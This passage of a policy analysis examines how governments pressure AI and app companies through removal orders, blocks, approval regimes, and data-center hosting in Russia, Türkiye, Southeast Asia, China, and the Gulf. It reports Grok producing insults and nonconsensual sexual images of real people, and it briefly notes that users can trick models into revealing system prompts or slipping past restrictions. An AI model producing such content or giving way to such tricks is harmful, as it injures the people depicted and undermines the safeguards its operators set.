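In September 2021 Google and Apple removed an app called Smart Voting from their Russian stores. Supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made it to tell people which candidate in their district was most likely to beat the ruling party, United Russia. They wanted to end the party's two-thirds majority in parliament, which let it amend the constitution alone. A Moscow court had banned Navalny's organizations as extremist in June, which gave officials a legal ground for demanding the app's removal.

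Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021) reports that Vadim Subbotin, deputy head of the telecoms regulator, warned on September 16 that the companies could be fined if they refused. Representatives of both companies attended a meeting at the upper house of parliament that day and, according to Subbotin, could not say what their employers would do. The app disappeared from both stores the next day, the first of three voting days.

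Officials warned of the fines in public, but the threats against staff are known only from anonymous sources. Meyer (2021), reporting for Bloomberg, cites a person close to Google who said officials had threatened to imprison its local employees. The authorities reportedly named the people they would prosecute. A source quoted by the broadcaster RFE/RL said Apple's employees had faced "bullying tactics and threats of arrest." The two accounts are consistent with each other and with the timing, since both companies had resisted the public demands until then.

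The Kremlin welcomed the removal and said the companies had complied with the law. Navalny called the people who ran them "cowardly and greedy," according to The Moscow Times' *Navalny accuses Google, Apple of becoming Putin's accomplices*. His aide Leonid Volkov said they had given in to blackmail. Neither company immediately answered RFE/RL's questions. The pressure also affected a third company, the messaging service Telegram, which removed a Smart Voting bot during the election. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said he was following Apple and Google.

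If the reports are right, this was coercion, because officials wanted one specific act and the penalty depended on whether the companies performed it. Russia could defend the fines as ordinary enforcement, but it is hard to make that defense for jailing a local employee over a decision that executives make in California.

In the bargaining model, a company can weigh a fine against the cost of complying because both are amounts of money. It can't put a prison sentence for an employee in the same terms, and few companies would accept even a small chance of one. Companies can reduce the danger by moving staff abroad. An app store can operate without anyone in the country, but an AI data center needs staff in the building.

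### Three governments and one chatbot

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where it also replies publicly to users who tag it. In July 2025 it reportedly answered questions in Turkish with insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison in Türkiye. A court in Ankara blocked some of the content, and Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a minister said Türkiye would ban Grok completely if necessary. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted against hate speech.

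In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

| Order | What the government wanted | Latest reported position |
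|---|---|---|
| Türkiye, July 9, 2025 | Removal of about 50 posts | Grok stayed available |
| Türkiye, September 2025 | A block on Grok's whole X account | Not enforced as of August 2026 |
| Indonesia, January 10, 2026 | Safeguards against fake sexual images | Access restored on conditions from February 1 |
| Malaysia, January 11, 2026 | Safeguards against fake sexual images | Access restored January 23, under monitoring |

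Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, reports that the September order in Türkiye cited national security and public order. The order would have stopped Grok's public replies but not the chatbot built into X, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes four cases between February 2025 and August 2026 in which courts blocked individual posts on the same grounds. The posts concerned allegations including stock market manipulation, fake diplomas and a deputy minister's relative getting a civil service job without the required exam. The first case predates the July order, which the press widely called the first of its kind.

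Blocking a post removes an answer the model has already given, but the model can still give the same answer to the next person who asks. To prevent that, a government has to make the company change the service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did.

On January 14, while both blocks were in force, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, according to Channels TV (2026). A week later, X representatives met Malaysian officials. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access after X confirmed the required safeguards were in place. The regulator had received 17 complaints about Grok, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).

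X gave Indonesia a written commitment to stronger technical safeguards, restrictions on certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Indonesian officials said they would check whether X kept its commitments and block Grok again if it did not. The company also told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market, including by excluding all pornographic content, according to AFP.

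It is hard to say how much either block achieved by itself, because X was under pressure from many countries at once. Both governments backed a demand with a penalty, but their actions count as regulation under the definition used here, because the governments were protecting identifiable victims and asked for nothing unrelated to that.

### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. Other sources said it would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content, and one said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would still get the global ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati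 law prohibits certain content, and users would be told when that happens.

OpenAI published its policy on local versions the same day, February 6, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Some of its principles apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life.

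The policy adds promises for products such as ChatGPT that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds.

A version that G42 ran for Emirati ministries might not count as a direct consumer product. In that case, only the general principles would clearly apply to it, not the promises on balance and disclosure. A chatbot that praised the monarchy to civil servants would arguably break none of those principles, though one that did so to the whole population might count as manipulation. Local law could also forbid OpenAI to give the promised notice of an omission, much as Chinese law can stop Sinnet from telling Amazon's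 cloud customers about official requests.

By August 2026, OpenAI's business customers could have their requests processed inside the UAE, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. Only GPT-5.2 was available this way, although OpenAI already had a newer family, GPT-5.6. On November 2, the Abu Dhabi government announced a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications, using chips inside the UAE. A G42 subsidiary also signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear whether any of this uses the version that Albergotti described. OpenAI's other named pilot, a ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, is less contentious.

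### How a company makes a model comply

A company can change what users see at four points, and most large services combine several of them.

| Method | Main cost | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Filter questions and answers | A second, smaller model on every request, and lawful answers blocked by mistake | A refusal or notice, if the company chooses to show one |
| Change the standing instructions | Almost nothing | Usually nothing, unless the company publishes them |
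| Train the model further | Examples and testing, repeated for each new model | Nothing, except by comparison with another version |
| Serve a separate copy or a different model | Dedicated chips, and often slower updates | Perhaps a different name or fewer features |

A filter is a program that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both. The simplest filters look for keywords, while better ones use a small AI model to classify the text. The computation needed to process a piece of text is roughly proportional to the model's size, so a filter with 8 billion parameters would add about 2 percent to the computation of a model that uses 400 billion. At a 100 MW site, the filter would use about 2 MW.

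Mistakes can matter more than the electricity. Suppose that people in a country send 10 million requests a day, that one in 1,000 asks for something illegal, and that the filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. If *r* is the illegal share, *s* the share of illegal requests caught and *f* the share of lawful requests blocked, the number of lawful requests blocked for each illegal one caught is

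*f*(1 − *r*) / (*s* × *r*).

In this example, the filter blocks 9,500 illegal requests a day and 99,900 lawful ones, or about 10.5 lawful requests for every illegal one. Another 500 illegal requests get through. A stricter government will usually want a higher catch rate, which tends to mean more wrongful blocks.

Standing instructions, or the system message, are text that the company places before every conversation. They might tell the model to avoid a subject or to call a disputed territory by a certain name. A company can change them in minutes, and users normally don't see them, but the model may not follow them and users can sometimes trick it into revealing them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, rules out using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products.

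In further training, the company changes the model's weights by showing the model many examples of acceptable responses or rewarding it for giving them. This takes far less computing than building the model. If the original training used 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and the adjustment uses 1 billion, it takes roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computing. Most of the expense comes from writing the examples and checking that the change has not damaged other answers, and the company has to do both again for every new model. Albergotti reports that OpenAI uses this kind of training for local versions because retraining a model from the start would cost too much.

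Retraining is also the hardest method for a user to detect. When a filter blocks an answer, the user at least knows that something is missing, but a retrained model can give a fluent answer that leaves the material out. Researchers can look for the change by asking the global version the same questions, if they still have access to it.

A separate copy of a model needs its own machines. If one copy fills a cabinet of 72 chips at $40,000 each, a national version with one spare cabinet would need about $5.8 million of hardware, or $1.4 million a year over four years. That cost is trivial in a large market but may be too much in a small country with few paying users. Companies can avoid some of the cost by storing local changes as a small add-on to the shared model, so that the same chips serve both versions.

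None of these methods is fully reliable. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, and determined users find wordings that get past its restrictions. No company can comply perfectly, so if a government demands perfect compliance, officials can choose when to punish a failure.

### China approves models before the public can use them

China has the most developed system of content rules for AI models. Before a company can offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a safety assessment and file with the authorities. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, a company must file a model that it has developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself. If its app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, it goes through a simpler registration.

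By June 30, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 988 filed services and 598 registered applications. Four months earlier, the totals were 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. About 48 services a month completed the filing over that period. Each product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number. Officials may take down a service that has not filed or registered as required, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

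The technical requirements are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, discrimination, breach of privacy and unreliable medical information. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to assess filings.

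The standard covers the whole life of a model. A company may not take training data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy." For testing, it should maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks before any filter is applied, so a foreign company could not bring in its global model unchanged and rely on a filter to pass.

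A model also could not pass by refusing every political question. The standard requires one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs." A model can therefore comply fully without showing the user that it has avoided anything. Enforcement may be looser in practice, and the editors of the English translation doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

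For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and the United States. They drew the topics from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's about 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less and make more factual errors. They were also more restrictive than the American models in English, so Chinese-language training data cannot be the whole explanation. But the study compared different companies' models, not one model before and after a filing, so it cannot show how much of the gap the approval rules caused.

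Foreign companies have got through the process by using Chinese models. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, one of the first foreign products to pass, runs on a model from Douyin, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the authorities cleared seven AI services for smartphones on July 15, 2026, including Apple's and Samsung's. Apple's service will use Alibaba's Qwen model, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026).

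BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Alibaba would filter Apple Intelligence's output to meet the Chinese government's requirements, but only on devices bought in China. Apple would keep its product and customers there, but another company would decide much of what the product may show them. China's cloud market has a similar arrangement.

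### Child safety, elections and reputations

There is a good case for local rules on AI output. A company that sells a service to millions of people in a country can hardly expect to be exempt from that country's laws on child abuse. The people in Grok's sexual images lived in particular countries, and their governments were the ones they could turn to. The European Union also acted, opening an investigation on January 26, 2026, into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

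Elections and defamation raise similar problems. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date can cause them to miss the election before anyone corrects the error. If a model falsely tells people that a shopkeeper in Jakarta is a convicted thief, the shopkeeper needs a remedy in Indonesia rather than having to sue in California. Without local rules, the models' answers would follow the preferences of a few American and Chinese companies that Indonesian voters did not choose.

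The same kinds of law can protect officials from scrutiny. Russia removed a voting guide by treating it as extremist material. Turkish courts cited national security to block posts about nepotism and fake diplomas. Lawyer Faruk Çayır, quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, warned that stopping AI systems from answering questions on particular subjects could amount to censorship in advance. In October 2026, 21 organizations urged X and other platforms to resist Turkish orders against hundreds of accounts, including those of journalists, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026). The government cited public safety. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports that by early December the orders had covered nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months.

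When a company builds a filter for a good reason, it also makes the next demand easier to meet. Once xAI can stop Grok from undressing people in images in Indonesia, it can block another subject with little extra work and can no longer argue that the change is technically impossible. The company may not want to object anyway, since Albergotti expects most customers to care more about getting work done than about sensitive political questions. He thinks the immediate risk to companies that censor is bad press.

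A defensible rule differs from an abusive one partly in its wording. A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent specifies the output and the victim, whereas "public order" can cover almost anything. It also matters whether users learn that the company has withheld something and whether anyone can challenge the rule in an independent court. OpenAI's promised notices would help inform users, but X's commitments to Indonesia concern safeguards, and there is no sign that they include telling users what Grok leaves out.

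### What hosting adds

A government can block an AI service for people in its territory wherever the servers are. Indonesia and Malaysia did so without needing any power over xAI's data centers. Blocks are imprecise, though, because chatbots encrypt their traffic. A network operator can see that someone is using the service but not what it is telling them, so the operator can only block the whole service or leave it alone. Users can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. VPNs are widely used in Türkiye.

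If the machines are in the country, officials can order the operator to install a filter, keep records of questions or let inspectors test the model. They can penalize the operator through its power supply, permits or staff. Russia showed that some of this is possible without a data center, but a data center gives the government more to threaten and makes it harder for the company to leave.

The increase in leverage can be large where a site mostly serves foreigners. Suppose a 100 MW site earns $200 million a month, including $20 million from local users, and a content rule would cost the company $30 million a month in business from customers who object to it. If the government could only block the service within the country, the company would lose at most $20 million a month, so it would refuse to comply. If the government could credibly threaten to shut the site, the company would comply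 if it thought the chance of a shutdown was above 15 percent ($30 million ÷ $200 million). Hosting a large site could therefore give a small country leverage over AI companies similar to what a country with a huge market, such as Indonesia, already has.

A host government could also apply its rules to everything served from the site, rather than only to local users, and so restrict what a chatbot tells people in other countries. None of the demands described above went that far. Smart Voting remained available outside Russia, the Turkish orders concerned access from Türkiye, and the reported limits on Apple's service apply to devices bought in China. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt those that are not.

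Some laws do apply to everything on a site. Most countries prohibit anyone from making or storing sexual images of children on their territory, whoever the customer is, and few people would object to applying that ban to a data center. Courts have also tried to control what people see abroad, but they relied on their authority over the company. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a firm's websites from its search results worldwide. The order was based on Google's business in Canada, not the location of its servers, and a US court then blocked its enforcement in the United States.

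A host that imposes political rules on everything a site serves could lose money, because the operator could send foreign users' requests to data centers in other countries if it had spare chips there. In the example above, the site would lose up to 90 percent of its revenue, and the host would lose the related taxes and power sales. The host's demand is more likely to work if spare chips are scarce or the site is too large for other sites to take over its work.

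Restrictions can also spread abroad without such a demand. If a company finds it cheaper to give everyone one cautious model than to maintain dozens of versions, a strict country's rule would affect people elsewhere. A government that is also a large customer may not need to threaten anyone, since it can write the content rules it wants into its contract. In the Gulf, the same government may also be the site's landlord, power supplier and investor.

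## The Gulf: where one government is landlord, power supplier, investor and customer

Gulf governments could put pressure on foreign AI companies in more ways than most hosts, because they and their companies own much of what an AI data center needs. Two accounts from 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) and *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security), describe missile damage, late chips and changed plans, but neither describes a host government threatening an operator. Two accounts cannot rule out such threats, especially where officials and executives are business partners and can make demands in private. This section therefore examines how exposed operators are to pressure, without claiming that Gulf governments have applied it.

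Pressure from the United States on the host governments is better documented. In return for American chips, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States. The US Commerce Department reportedly approved the first large shipments only after pressing the Emiratis to deliver on their investment pledges.

### One campus in Abu Dhabi and several plans in Saudi Arabia

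The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that a consortium under G42, an Emirati AI company, would build a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1,000 MW cluster for OpenAI.

Very little, if any, of this was running by late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, still listed working capacity as zero on November 23. The group expected two buildings to provide 200 MW in December and the full 1,000 MW to be ready around January 2028. But its latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of others, so these dates could easily be wrong by several months.

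The other 4,000 MW may not go on the same site. After Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, Emirati officials began to revise the plan. Four people told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the sites out would change who can pressure them, since each of the seven emirates has its own ruler and controls its own land.

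Saudi Arabia's projects center on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain plans more than 6,000 MW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). At the $40,000 per chip assumed in the Thai example, chips for 6,000 MW would cost about $120 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would cover about 2 percent of that.

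*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center with Humain for his company xAI. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 MW of AI computing capacity, starting that quarter. Of this, 50 MW is for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

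The table shows who does what. Entries with "probably" are inferences, mostly from how each country organizes its land and electricity.

| | Stargate UAE | Humain's Saudi sites |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 1,000 MW, within a 5,000 MW plan | More than 6,000 MW |
| In service | None confirmed by late November 2026 | Some Nvidia chips since December 2025, total unclear |
| Land and buildings | G42 builds, probably on land from the emirate | Humain, probably on state land |
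| Power | Probably Abu Dhabi's state-controlled utilities | Probably Saudi Electricity Company |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Humain, though xAI may own those it uses |
| Running the machines | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 announcement | Humain or its tenants |
| Buying the output | OpenAI, whose customers include the Emirati government | Saudi agencies, xAI and the unnamed American customer |

Many of these entries involve the same few people and institutions. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42 and chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI companies. In Saudi Arabia, the fund that owns Humain also owns about three-quarters of the electricity company.

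In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the foreign investor loses bargaining power to the host once it has sunk its money in the country. In Abu Dhabi, if Epoch AI is right about who owns the chips, the Emirati side has sunk most of the money, an estimated $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. OpenAI could lose computing power, and perhaps the secrecy of its models, but it has no building or chips there that could be seized.

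### The levers over the first 200 MW

The next table goes through the levers for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE. The times are estimates.

| Lever | Who could use it | How fast | What OpenAI and Oracle could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | State utilities | Minutes | Use backup power briefly, send users' requests abroad |
| Entry to the site | G42 or the police | Hours | Cancel passwords and keys from abroad |
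| Computing capacity | G42, as probable owner of the chips | When the contract ends, or sooner if G42 breaks it | Rent elsewhere, withdraw their software, sue |
| Visas | Federal authorities | Weeks or months | Work remotely, train local staff |
| Permits for more buildings | Local authorities | Months | Expand in another country |
| Taxes | Federal government | Months | Buy less capacity, claim under the contract |
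| Rules on content | Regulators | Days | Comply, or serve foreign users from elsewhere |
| Government contracts | Ministries and G42 | At signing or renewal | Accept the terms or lose the business |
| Investment | MGX and other state funds | At the next funding round | Find other investors |

Electricity is the fastest of these, but cutting it off would be expensive for Abu Dhabi. Based on the Carnegie study's revenue figure, 200 MW would bring in nearly $400 million a month. If OpenAI pays half of that to G42 for the machines and stops paying when they stop, a month without power would cost each company nearly $200 million. If OpenAI owned the data center and its machines, the Emirati side would lose mainly the electricity sales, about $9 million a month at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. G42's ownership therefore makes *K*, the host's cost of carrying out the threat, more than 20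 times as high.

Those costs fall on different Emirati companies, and a government in a serious dispute might accept them. OpenAI would also struggle to protect itself with its own generators, because the state oil company, ADNOC, supplies most of the country's gas. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That could strain the grid and give officials a real reason to ration the campus's power during a hot summer, as Kazakhstan did with its cryptocurrency mines.

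Carrying out a threat to rent the chips to someone else would cost G42 much less, because it would lose income only while the new tenant moved in. If OpenAI needed six months to find equivalent capacity, it would lose about $1.2 billion. OpenAI should then give in to a demand that cost $200 million if it put the chance of losing the machines above 17 percent ($200 million ÷ $1.2 billion). An owner of the chips in Abu Dhabi can both stop the machines and use them, whereas Kazakhstan could only stop the miners' machines.

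G42's contract and American export rules would limit its options. The approved recipients of advanced chips in the UAE include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and xAI, so G42 could probably replace OpenAI with one of them without upsetting the US government. But these companies are the most likely to ask why OpenAI had to leave.

The slower forms of pressure also affect the host's own companies. Only about 15 percent of AI workers in the UAE were educated there, according to an industry report cited by Just Security. A general visa delay would therefore hurt G42 as well as its tenants, so officials would have to hold up particular applications to avoid that. A company with 20 foreign specialists on ordinary two-year work permits would need ten renewals a year. If all 20 held the ten-year "golden" visas that the UAE gives some skilled workers, it would need only two. The Emirati hiring quota matters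 little by comparison.

Physical access is the hardest risk to measure. G42's staff or contractors will probably be in the building every day, and the man who controls the company also oversees national security. As in China, encryption may not protect a model while it is in use. OpenAI could protect its most valuable unreleased models by keeping them off the site, but the site would then be less useful for research and would mainly serve customers.

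The Emirati government is also a customer, so it can put its demands into a contract. It may have done so with the version of ChatGPT that G42 and OpenAI were developing. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the country to advanced models. As OpenAI wins more government business, it has more to lose in a dispute, but the ministries would also come to rely on OpenAI.

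### State funds and the Saudi headquarters rule

Gulf states also own shares in the companies they host. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Stargate's American data centers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI financing round.

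A fund has more influence over OpenAI before it pays, while the company is counting on its money. Once it has paid, a small shareholding doesn't let it decide where OpenAI trains its models. Suppose a company wants to raise $25 billion by selling new shares, and a Gulf fund that had promised a fifth of the money pulls out. If the remaining investors demand a price 4 percent lower, the company has to sell about 4 percent more shares to raise the same sum, which costs its existing owners roughly $1 billion. That is a serious loss, close to the cost of losing the 200 MW for five months in the example above.

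After the fund has paid, a dispute that damages the company also damages the fund's investment. This again reverses the obsolescing bargain, because the host's money is now the money that is hard to withdraw. The UAE has taken on more of this risk by promising to pay for AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large and powerful as what it builds at home. Epoch AI estimates that 1,000 MW costs $37.9 billion, so matching the full campus would cost about $190 billion. Economists who study contracts call such arrangements an exchange of hostages, because each side leaves something valuable within the other's reach and both become more careful.

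Saudi Arabia uses its purchasing power more openly. In February 2021 it announced that, from January 1, 2024, government bodies would stop signing contracts with foreign companies whose regional headquarters were in another Middle Eastern country. Many of those headquarters were in Dubai. A company that moves must employ at least 15 people at the new headquarters within a year, and it pays no Saudi income tax on the headquarters' work for 30 years. By 2025 officials had licensed regional headquarters for more than 600 companies.

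The rule does not cover contracts worth up to 1 million riyals (about $267,000), and agencies can ask a committee for an exemption. They can also accept a bid from a company without a Saudi headquarters if the bid is technically the best and at least 25 percent cheaper than the next best.

Moving is cheap for a large cloud company. If each of the 15 employees cost $300,000 a year, the headquarters would cost $4.5 million a year, which the company could recover from $22.5 million in annual sales to the government at a 20 percent profit margin. A company that only rented space for training models and sold nothing to the government would have no reason to move. It is less clear how the rule applies to contracts with state-owned companies such as Humain.

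By the definition used here, Saudi Arabia's headquarters rule is closer to a strict condition of doing business than to coercion. The government applied it to every industry, gave almost three years' notice and said openly that it wanted the jobs and spending. The rule does resemble coercion in some respects, since the government stated a demand and a penalty, and the location of a regional office has little to do with the quality of a cloud service. It gives officials no direct say over a data center, but it brings senior executives into the country, where the government can pressure them in person.

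The UAE and Saudi Arabia also limit each other. A company can satisfy the Saudi rule only by choosing Riyadh over Dubai, and the UAE could respond with better terms or with a rule of its own. An AI company with sites in both countries could buy its next capacity in whichever country treated it better.

### What restrains the hosts

The hosts' greatest weakness is that they need American chips, and the United States has used that need as leverage for some time. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how the Biden administration supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 while tightening chip exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, apparently to each of G42 and Humain, with security and reporting conditions. Hours earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000.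 At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's Abilene site, 35,000 chips would use about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

Washington eased its export controls on advanced AI chips for the UAE in July 2026 but made no similar change for Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the easing as recognition of the UAE's status as a defense partner and its support in the war with Iran. Emirati government agencies can now receive the chips without a license, as can G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight named American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle.

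Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. Squire Patton Boggs's note *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* is more reserved, pointing out that the rule widens the exceptions for recipients approved by name but leaves the underlying licensing system in place. Both descriptions are fair, since G42 can import a great many chips for now, but an Emirati company not on the list still needs a license or an approval of its own. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors.

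The approvals of G42 and Core42 are also temporary. Under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), they expire automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their approval. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

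The deadline means Washington can simply let G42's approval expire rather than revoke it, just as a host can with short work permits. A threat to evict OpenAI in early 2027 would be particularly risky for G42, because the American officials deciding whether to renew its approval would hear about it at once. The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, so G42 could lose the ability to import chips for a building while its tenants there could still import them.

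If G42 does become an American company, American officials will have more authority over it, and the host government will have a foreign-owned company where it once had one run by the president's brother. But the buildings, electricity and many of the staff will still be in the UAE. The change in ownership alone would not make clear whose orders the managers would follow in a crisis.

This dependence continues after the first delivery. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 1,000 MW supports about 500,000 chips. If they last four years, G42 would need about 125,000 new chips a year to keep Stargate UAE at full capacity, and 625,000 a year for a 5,000 MW campus. Epoch AI infers from reported export agreements that G42 and Oracle could get 100,000 a year, about 25,000 fewer than the first phase would need.

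A ban on spare parts would work more slowly. Under the assumptions in the Georgia case, about a fifth of the first 200 MW would be out of use after a year without repairs. Technicians could reduce the loss by combining working parts from broken trays.

The hosts depend on American software too, but they could replace some of it. If OpenAI withdrew its models, G42 could install another company's models or the Falcon models, which were developed in Abu Dhabi.

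The hosts also have to compete for tenants, and the war has made that harder. Just Security uses a cost model that two of its contributors had already published. In that model, a 100 MW data center in the UAE took an average of 22 months to connect before the war, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security then adds a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment per year. Under those assumptions, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States. For the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, the insurance would cost about $38 million a year. The delay would cost more than $500 million, based on the Carnegie study's estimate for an American site.

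Abu Dhabi has a strong reason to treat its first tenants well, because one public dispute with OpenAI could put off the companies it needs for the remaining 4,000 MW. This incentive is strongest while most of the campus is unbuilt, and it may weaken if demand for computing power grows so much that tenants have nowhere else to go.

### Trump's threat to tax companies that build abroad

Operators in the Gulf can also face pressure from their home governments. On November 20, 2026, President Trump told a White House news conference that the United States would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He said China would otherwise take all of them, and he named one project, in Finland, that his administration would not allow (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

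Trump gave no rate, date or list of companies for the tax. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. A company would therefore have little basis for estimating how likely the tax is. The statement fits the definition of coercion because it combines a demand with a penalty, but here the home state is threatening its own companies.

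It is also unclear whether the tax would apply to Stargate UAE. Trump attended the campus's unveiling in 2025, and his administration made it easier to supply in July 2026. G42 is building the site, so OpenAI could argue that it is only renting computing power. But if G42 becomes an American company to keep its chips, it might owe a tax on American companies that build abroad. The xAI site in Saudi Arabia could raise a similar question, depending on whether xAI or Humain pays for construction.

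Epoch AI's figures put the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE at about $30 billion, so even a 10 percent tax on construction and equipment would come to $3 billion. The host might offer cheaper power or land to offset the tax and save the project. The threat of a tax therefore weakens the host's bargaining position over sites that haven't been built. It helps a company much less once its machines are running abroad, unless the tax also covers replacement chips.

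Congress adds to the uncertainty. Hancock reports that Democratic and Republican leaders were pressing for chip controls in the annual defense bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Just Security had predicted that such a win would bring closer scrutiny of the Gulf deals. Just Security also notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump and Witkoff families before the November 2025 chip approvals. This timing gives lawmakers a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals. The new Congress will meet about three months before G42's approval expires.

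### Which side depends more on the other

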